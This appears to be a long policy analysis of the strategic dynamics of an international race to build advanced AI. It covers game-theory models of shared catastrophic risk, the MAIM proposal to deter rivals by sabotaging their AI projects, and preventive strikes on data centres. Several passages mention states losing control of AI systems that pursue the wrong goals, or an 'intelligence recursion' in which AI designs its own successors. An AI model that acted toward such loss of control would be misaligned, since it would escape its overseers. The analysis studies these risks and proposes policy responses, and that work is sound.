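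Earlier attacks have made weapons facilities harder to find and destroy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants, and to build walls that would blow away and leave the rest of a building standing. Iran and North Korea also scattered and hid their facilities.

Attacks also work better when the target cannot easily replace what it loses. France refused to rebuild Osirak, whereas Iran makes its own centrifuges and has many trained engineers. In the Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that a country at an early stage may give up after an attack because starting again costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology may rush to build a bomb. Syria fits this pattern, but Iraq fits it less well because it had little nuclear industry in 1981 and still tried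 harder after the attack. Another drawback of attacking early is that the evidence that a country wants a bomb is weakest then.

The third condition is weak retaliation. Iraq was busy fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria chose to keep quiet. North Korea could have answered a raid in 1994 by invading the South, and the American general Gary Luck warned that "they will be coming south". Iran's response in June 2025 was limited, but in 2026, when its enemies were trying to overthrow the regime, it blocked the Strait of Hormuz.

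Finally, the target can rebuild after the bombing unless somebody keeps up the pressure. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes will work for long, and thinks the attacker also has to address the security fears that make the target want a bomb. Inspectors could search Iraq for years after 1991 because the country had lost a war and the UN kept sanctions in place until it disarmed. Iran has accepted no such terms. Each new threat to bomb it gives its leaders another reason to keep inspectors out, and without inspectors the United States and Israel know less about what to hit.

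## Does the prospect of shared ruin restrain an AI race?

In a race to build advanced AI, people who understand the danger and want to live may still behave as recklessly as an adversary that cannot be deterred. They may think that any disaster will happen whether or not they take part.

### Tan's cancellation result

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, gives this argument a mathematical form. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the winner would dominate its rival militarily and economically. If the system is not safe, both states lose D.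 Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when its payoff as leader is higher. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out of the comparison. The state therefore deploys when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

however large D is. With π = 0.7, I = 1 and S = 0, it deploys for any prize above about 1.4. If D is 1,000, though, deployment is worth more than nothing only when the prize is above 430. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For a prize of 10, the leader expects to lose 294 and deploys anyway, because the follower expects to lose 300. Doubling D leaves the lower threshold at 1.4 and raises the upper one to about 859, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

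Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as both sides have secure retaliatory forces. Waiting is then worth zero, and a first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With the same numbers the threshold is again 430, and it rises to 859 when D doubles. A larger catastrophe therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

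The nuclear formula is identical to the upper threshold in the AI race when S is zero. The two cases differ only because Tan assumes that waiting keeps a state safe in the nuclear case but gives it no protection in the AI race. Neither assumption always holds. A government that expects a surprise nuclear attack does not think waiting is safe, and if an AI developer waits, its rival may wait too.

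### A simplified example

The following example, which is simpler than Tan's model, shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of ruin if anyone deploys. Ruin would cost each state 1,000, the prize is 10, and a state that joins the race has even odds of winning it. If the rival will deploy whatever happens, the state can expect

racing: 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −296.5

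waiting: −0.3 × 1,000 = −300

Racing is better by 3.5, and it would still be better by 3.5 if ruin cost a million. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | Racing | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys anyway, and joining adds no risk | −296.5 | −300 | race |
| Joining raises the chance of ruin to 32% | −316.6 | −300 | wait |
| If this state waits, there is a 2% chance that the rival will too | −296.5 | −294 | wait |
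| If this state waits, the rival certainly will too | −296.5 | 0 | wait |

Joining a race could easily add risk, because a developer with a competitor close behind has less time for testing. In this example, an increase in risk of about 0.35 percentage points is enough to make waiting better. The size of the loss from ruin also matters again. If joining adds two percentage points of risk, racing is better than waiting only when that loss would be less than 170.

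A simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that the leading country's own choice can greatly affect the risk of catastrophe. That risk was 80 per cent when two countries raced at full speed and 29 per cent when one of them paused for a year to do safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowered it only to 27 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country has finished. If the follower's development remains dangerous after that, even a joint pause of two years leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

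A state's restraint can also lead its rival to wait. By definition, a state in Tan's suicide region would rather nobody deployed, so it would wait if it were confident that its rival would too. In the example, deploying alone would be worth −293, compared with zero if both waited.

Delay also helps in Tan's own model, because the chance of a safe system, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.2 a year, π is 63 per cent after five years and 70 per cent after six. With D at 1,000, a year's delay by both sides would reduce the expected loss by about 67, far more than the 3.5 a state gains by racing.

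Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may fairly describe the last weeks before deployment, but it is less convincing for the years before, when governments can still negotiate and each can see some of what the other is doing.

### Restraint when both sides have a choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the earlier decision of how fast to develop AGI. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risks. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. Acceleration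 by either country exposes both to an expected harm of c.

The advantage of accelerating is then (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is smaller than this, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, neither gains by breaking away from mutual restraint. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, which make the advantage 24. One country's payoffs are:

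| Expected harm and own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10, baseline | 60 | 26 |
| c = 10, accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| c = 30, baseline | 60 | 6 |
| c = 30, accelerate | 54 | 30 |

When c is 30, a country keeps to the baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it accelerates too and gains 24 by doing so. This gain is the same at any value of c, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the harm. Tan's cancellation therefore also occurs in this model, but only when the rival accelerates.

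Most governments would be unsure what the rival will do. If h is the chance that it keeps to the baseline, these payoffs imply that a country accelerates when

24 > h × c

This has the same form as the deterrence condition, G > p × L, except that the chance of the rival's restraint replaces the chance of retaliation. A country needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same if c is 30, but only 2.4 per cent confident if c is 1,000. The prospect of shared ruin can therefore restrain a race between rivals who trust each other very little, and it loses all effect only when h is zero.

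Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. They note that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. The harm would then no longer cancel, even in the right-hand column. In their baseline, both countries continue to work towards AGI rather than pausing.

In a version of the game with many rounds, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by accelerating. The threat is weaker when AGI is close, because there is less time left to punish cheating.

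Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, is more pessimistic. In its basic model, cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repeated play helps, but in both models a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

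### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does.

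Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because a race increases several largely independent dangers. Even if engineers learn to make AI do what its owners want, the owners could misuse it, or a country that is falling behind could start a preventive war. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival might steal or copy the leader's models before the lead became decisive. They raise the payoff when nobody races from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits. The result is a stag hunt, in which holding back is better if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. But they chose the numbers to rank the outcomes, so the one-third threshold is only an illustration.

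Katzke and Futerman (2024) also described the race as a problem of trust. They argued that if AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, this would tempt the United States to race but also make a race extremely dangerous for it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, as in the situation Tan describes. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that races encourages its rival to race too by convincing it that it has no choice. Part of their evidence was that no race to AGI had begun by mid-2025, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between countries. This evidence is now out of date, at least for companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and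 the heads of several competitors soon supported him.

### What rivals can see of each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The leader can reduce the danger for everyone by slowing down, which is impossible in Tan's model.

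The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster strikes during a race. In one example, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are possible. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. At 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival always races does only about 1.5 per cent worse than if it had raced.

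High risk does not guarantee restraint in this model. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would take too long. The firms also consider only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms cared about the harm to others.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, a joint slowdown may survive only if each firm discovers the other's progress quickly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when firms learn about each other very slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Tan agrees that monitoring helps early in a race, but warns that a follower who learns that its rival is about to deploy could make a final sprint.

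People may also race when the danger is not shared. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk of a setback, so the risk did not cancel out. Those choices depended on the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, as well as on appetite for risk. The stakes were far below extinction, but the result suggests that some people would race even where Tan's argument gives them no reason to.

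### Leaders who think the risk is nil

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way. A leader who thinks there is no danger sets c at zero and accelerates regardless of what his rival does, however much he fears death.

His disbelief can also lead a government that takes the danger seriously to join the race. If that government knows he will race, h is zero, and it gains 24 by accelerating even if it expects a loss of 1,000. Staying out is better for it only if its entry would add enough risk or its restraint might change his mind.

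*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the real danger is. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two states both pause if they think losing control would be harmful enough, and both race if they think it would do little harm. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

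Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving towards caution. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls are weak evidence of what the few people who run governments and AI companies think. According to an article on Tan's argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe. If either government does not, better information might slow the race more than Tan's model implies.

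A leader may also accept that AI is dangerous but think his own system would be safer than his rival's. Rivals can all believe this, though at most one of them is right. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy first a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If a developer thinks its own system is 75 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and D is 1,000, the premium is 50. The prize of 10, less the cost of deployment, adds only 6.5. Doubling D doubles the premium, so the developers most afraid of disaster may be the most eager to win. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

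Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. One of his remedies would make a developer forfeit a deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, which he admits nobody could pay if D is the loss from global ruin. Another remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers used above for his model, the loser would need a guarantee of about 49.9 per cent of it and would have to trust a winner powerful enough to break the promise.

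A limited disaster could have more effect on a leader who had thought there was no risk. It might raise his estimate of c enough for him to prefer restraint, and a rival who noticed the change would have more reason to hold back too.

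## Would threats of sabotage stop a reckless AI developer?

A shared danger does not restrain a developer who thinks it is imaginary or expects disaster whatever he does. Other states might still restrain him by threatening to wreck his project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers build their relations in AI around this threat. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, at the time.

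### The premises and the ladder

The argument is that a rival government would see another state's effort to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival. That state could keep control of the superintelligence and use it to develop weapons that left everyone else at its mercy, or it could lose control of the AI, which might then destroy everyone. The rival would therefore act before either could happen.

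A powerful state would also have the means to act against a reckless developer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block their supplies of equipment for months or years.

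Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the possible attacks as a ladder that begins with espionage. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil the training of a new AI model. Open cyberattacks come next, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by physical attacks on the data centre itself. The top rung is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Climbing one rung at a time gives the developer a chance to back down.

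The proposal is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on making the standoff safer. The advice includes these measures:

- Governments should tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and what each rung of the ladder means.
- They should improve their cyberattacks so that they have less need of missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities.
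- They should use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.
- They should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a preparation for racing.

### "Restricted to rational actors"

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like mutual assured destruction, requires that destabilising AI capabilities be "restricted to rational actors". They must mean something narrower than Schelling's sense of "rational", which can include a man who ranks his faith above his life. The standoff needs leaders who have something to lose and will give up a project to protect what they have.

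Hendrycks and colleagues pair deterrence with controls on AI chips because a carefully explained escalation ladder has little effect on a rogue regime or an extremist group that has smuggled in enough chips to build dangerous AI. Great powers already have the capability, so deterrence has to work on their intentions, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the capability of rogue actors. Governments restrict access to plutonium for the same reason.

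Chip controls can keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small dictatorships. They cannot do much about a great power that already owns the chips and later comes under a reckless leader. That adversary would no longer value its own survival, as deterrence requires, and stopping chip smuggling would not change that.

### Stopping or being stopped

The threat of sabotage works only on a developer who would rather stop than have others stop him. Sabotage that disables a project is denial by force, and it works as well on a fanatic as on anyone else because it removes his chance of success regardless of what he values.

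In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a determined state would prefer stopping its AI programme to risking an attack. They argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since the state loses its programme either way.

A little algebra shows how much damage this objection does. Let V be what the developer gains if he completes the project, H what he has if he halts, and M what he has left if sabotage stops him. Let s be the chance that it does. He races when

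(1 − s)V + sM > H

If halting is exactly as bad as sabotage, H equals M, and the condition becomes V > H for any s below 1. The chance of sabotage then no longer affects the decision, much as the size of the disaster did not affect it in Tan's model. A developer who is 99 per cent sure that his rivals will stop him still races, because he loses nothing by trying.

When halting is better than sabotage, he gives up once s exceeds (V − H) / (V − M). The values below are illustrative.

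| Situation | V | H | M | Chance of sabotage that would stop him racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting and sabotage leave him equally badly off | 100 | 0 | 0 | nothing short of certainty |
| If he halts, he keeps his data centres for ordinary use | 100 | 20 | 0 | over 80% |
| His rival also agrees to halt | 100 | 60 | 0 | over 40% |
| Attacks on other targets follow the sabotage | 100 | 20 | −50 | over 53% |
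| The prize is ten times larger | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | over 98% |

The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. A state that stops short of superintelligence can still use its chips for medicine, business and ordinary military work, which it could not do if it pressed on and its data centres were destroyed. But the objection does apply to the lower rungs of the ladder. A hacker who spoils one training run leaves the chips intact, so M stays close to H and the developer loses little by trying.

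The table also separates denial, which raises s, from punishment, which pushes M below what the developer would have if he had halted. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could make s high enough. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them. He concludes that deterrers would have to threaten attacks on non-AI targets, which is more likely to start a war.

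Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that pursued superintelligence "at all costs". Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might steer it towards safer ones, and protecting its data centres would take money and time. If it carried on regardless, other states would know it was reckless and could justify stronger action. They also say that in practice no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

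Most of this reply is about slowing or exposing a developer who cannot be deterred, which is sensible but is not deterrence. The last claim depends on no state being such a developer.

Whether a developer leaves its data centres exposed to attack may not reveal much about whether it is reckless. Suppose 20 per cent of developers are reckless, and 90 per cent of those would fortify their data centres. If 60 per cent of cautious developers would also fortify theirs for fear of attack, seeing a fortified data centre raises the estimated chance that its owner is reckless only from 20 to 27 per cent. If just 10 per cent of cautious developers would fortify, the estimate rises to 69 per cent. An agreement to leave data centres lightly protected would therefore make fortification a much clearer sign of recklessness.

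### Red lines

A developer can obey a threat only if he knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. A recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice it and respond, and by then the developer would be close to a decisive weapon. Developers could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more of their research to AI each month. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Even its makers may not know what it can do until they have trained it.

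He also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but the threat is credible only if a state can detect the act it threatens to punish, and it needs the inspections to do that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could later support earlier red lines. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies.

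Vague limits restrain people who want to stay well clear of them, but are less effective on a developer who is willing to take risks. If the developer takes ten small steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of provoking an attack, the total chance is about 40 per cent, but no single step looks very dangerous. Each step that goes unanswered may also convince the developer that the threat was a bluff.

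Abecassis would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to see, and a state that detected a violation would have more time to act. But states would have to give up some harmless uses of AI, or wait longer for them.

### Retaliation and attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on almost every point. A government can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be confident that its own missiles will get through in reply. With AI, it may not know who attacked it, and its own sabotage may fail because the developer can rebuild or move the work to other data centres.

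Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the developer doesn't know who did it.

That answers the objection for the damage sabotage does, but only partly for the threat of it. A developer who cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, or does not know who is responsible, cannot learn what he should stop doing. Covert attacks are therefore better at delaying a project than at persuading anyone to abandon it.

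Fear of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat deters attacks on power stations, it may also deter the attacks on American data centres on which MAIM depends.

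Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has become less encouraging since they made it in September 2025, because Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. A developer whose data centres were attacked would have the same reason to hide what was left.

### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China can watch the other closely enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and not show up in satellite photographs. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having spent far less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, and each country would have to watch many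 laboratories at once. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's work can usually steal it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise warns against assuming that great powers will recognise the last threshold before superintelligence.

A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 in every 100 large AI projects are such bids, and intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of them but also raise false alarms over 10 per cent of the rest. For every 100 projects, the agencies would raise about 14 alarms, of which fewer than five would be real. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 per cent, more than four in five alarms would be real.

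False alarms waste attacks and also weaken the threat, since a developer has less reason to halt if his rivals may attack him anyway. In the example where he keeps his data centres by halting, halting was worth 20. If he thinks there is an even chance that his rivals will destroy the data centres by mistake, halting is worth only 10, and the chance of sabotage needed to stop him rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

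Arnold fears a spiral like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, set off by each side's belief that the other has seen its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would be opaque and frightening even without MAIM. They are right that the suspicion would exist in any case. But a government that has promised to act on its suspicions and has an attack ready will do more harm when it is wrong. Much depends on whether the threats lead to inspections.

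### RAND's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and both would gather as much intelligence as they could. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to damage.

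Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which held because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. MAIM would instead make the threat of striking first a permanent policy. He also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A developer that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

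Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar policy, also for RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience also helps a country compete, because its long-run gains from AI depend partly on how well it copes with accidents and misuse.

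Mueller also describes how a state might prevent attacks on its own AI projects, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The state can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward its rivals so that they prefer the status quo. Retaliation is difficult if the attack is covert, so the state has to rely more on protection and reassurance.

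Reassuring rivals is also difficult, because a state with superintelligence could break any promise and nobody could punish it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* mentions one possible answer, which is for American developers to design their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the US government would accept such a strict limit. Rivals would also need a way to verify that the AI had this rule.

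The RAND strategies suit a world in which AI improves gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country ever gains a sudden and total advantage. If he is right, the main reason for MAIM largely disappears. But better-protected power grids may not help much if a recursion produces a sudden leap.

The two approaches also differ on whether data centres should be built to withstand attack. Resilience would protect them from a nervous rival who misreads the evidence, but it would protect a reckless developer's data centres just as well. MAIM would leave data centres exposed, which makes both mistaken and justified attacks easier.

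### A cautious state, a dictator and a group that wants catastrophe

A cautious state that fears losing control of AI needs little deterring. Its main difficulty, as Katzke and Futerman argued, is trusting its rival, and the ability to sabotage the rival could partly replace that trust. If the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, and a 70 per cent chance that sabotage would stop a rival that did not, then the chance that the rival does not get ahead is 85 per cent. In the RAND game of the previous section, with an expected harm of 30, a country needed to be 80 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. The 85 per cent chance would meet that threshold if a rival stopped by sabotage counts as one that held back. For two cautious states, MAIM's inspections and RAND's assurances could both help, and the assurances carry less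 risk of an accidental war.

Delaney estimates the odds in a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, and the last estimate depends on the developer's character. Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because its voters would not want a nuclear war over AI. With a leader who would never back down, that estimate falls to zero. The sabotage might still cause some delay, unless China held off because it expected the leader to escalate.

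A dictator who expects either to rule the world or to be overthrown is much harder to influence. If he believes that stopping would lead to his overthrow, H is zero. If sabotage would also lead to his overthrow, M is zero too. His case is then the first row of the table, where he has a reason to race unless sabotage is certain.

Offering a reckless developer a safe way out could do more than further threats, just as the cornered ruler might accept exile. A higher chance of sabotage would make the developer willing to settle for less. He also depends on engineers and officials who may have more to lose than he does.

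Such a dictator could also be the one making the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. MAIM gives the most leverage to the government least afraid of escalation, which may not be the one with the best judgement about AI.

A group that wants catastrophe will not respond to any of these threats or promises. Its members would count losing control of the AI as a success, and an attack that failed to stop them would destroy nothing they valued. The group would also have no reason to announce its project or accept inspectors. The police took years to learn much about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, and an AI project in a data centre that also ran ordinary services would be harder to spot than a chemical plant.

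The remaining option is denial. Training the most advanced AI currently takes an enormous number of chips, so chip controls are a serious obstacle to a group that wants to train its own. Stealing a finished model would take fewer resources, and MAIM could make theft easier. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. Developers would then need defences that stop terrorists but let in a foreign intelligence service, and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses if they found them or bought them from someone who had.

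## When would a state strike AI facilities, and what would that achieve?

A government that cannot deter a rival's AI project might try to destroy the data centres the project depends on. At least one American analyst has recommended that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough. Nobody is known to have bombed a data centre to stop the development of advanced AI, although Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026 for other reasons.

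### The conditions for an attack

The fullest analysis of the temptation comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether states might go to war to win the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the final version in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). It names four variables:

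- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would prevent that shift
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make extreme demands once it is stronger.

These variables fit the earlier condition for a first strike. D is now the loss from being at a rival's mercy, and w, the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it, replaces q × a. With s still the share of the danger that an attack would remove and K its cost, a government attacks when

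s × w × D > K

Suppose D is 1,000 and the main risk of attacking is a 5 per cent chance of a war that would also do 1,000 units of harm, so K is 50. All these values are illustrative.

| What the leaders believe | w | s | K | s × w × D | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will change the balance of power slowly | 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | no |
| A hostile rival will soon be able to dominate them | 60% | 30% | 50 | 180 | yes |
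| The same, but the rival has dispersed and protected its data centres | 60% | 5% | 50 | 30 | no |
| The same as the second row, but an attack is 25% likely to start a war | 60% | 30% | 250 | 180 | no |

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement about preventive attacks. This is probably because a country with AGI, unlike one that is behind, could use it to make its attack more effective and to blunt the retaliation, which would raise s and lower K.

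The danger grows if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

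### Fear of a decisive advantage

A rival might attack AI facilities even if its fears about AGI were mistaken. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way in everything indefinitely. But they think a foreign government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear war to stop the United States from gaining one. Such a government may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American national power.

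Patell and Guest point out that a rival would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival puts these three chances at 50, 40 and 30 per cent. Then w is only 6 per cent, and with s at 30 per cent the expected benefit of attacking is 18, well below the loss of 50. If progress in AI raises the first two chances to 90 per cent each, the benefit rises to 73 and the rival attacks. If the United States can then persuade the rival that the third chance is 15 per cent, the benefit falls to about 36 and the rival does not attack.

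Persuading the rival would be difficult, since a country with superintelligence could break its promises. Patell and Guest add that its leaders may change, or their aims may change once they have so much power. They therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI in this way, though they admit that some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

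In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks the fear of domination is exaggerated. As long as a country's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, a rival with AGI cannot safely invade it. To disarm the country, the rival would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, without having tested the whole operation. If the operation had 1,000 steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of complete success. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop the country from smuggling a bomb into the rival's territory, and Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

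He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that anyone who believed this should want to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, because no country could trust even its own government with such powers.

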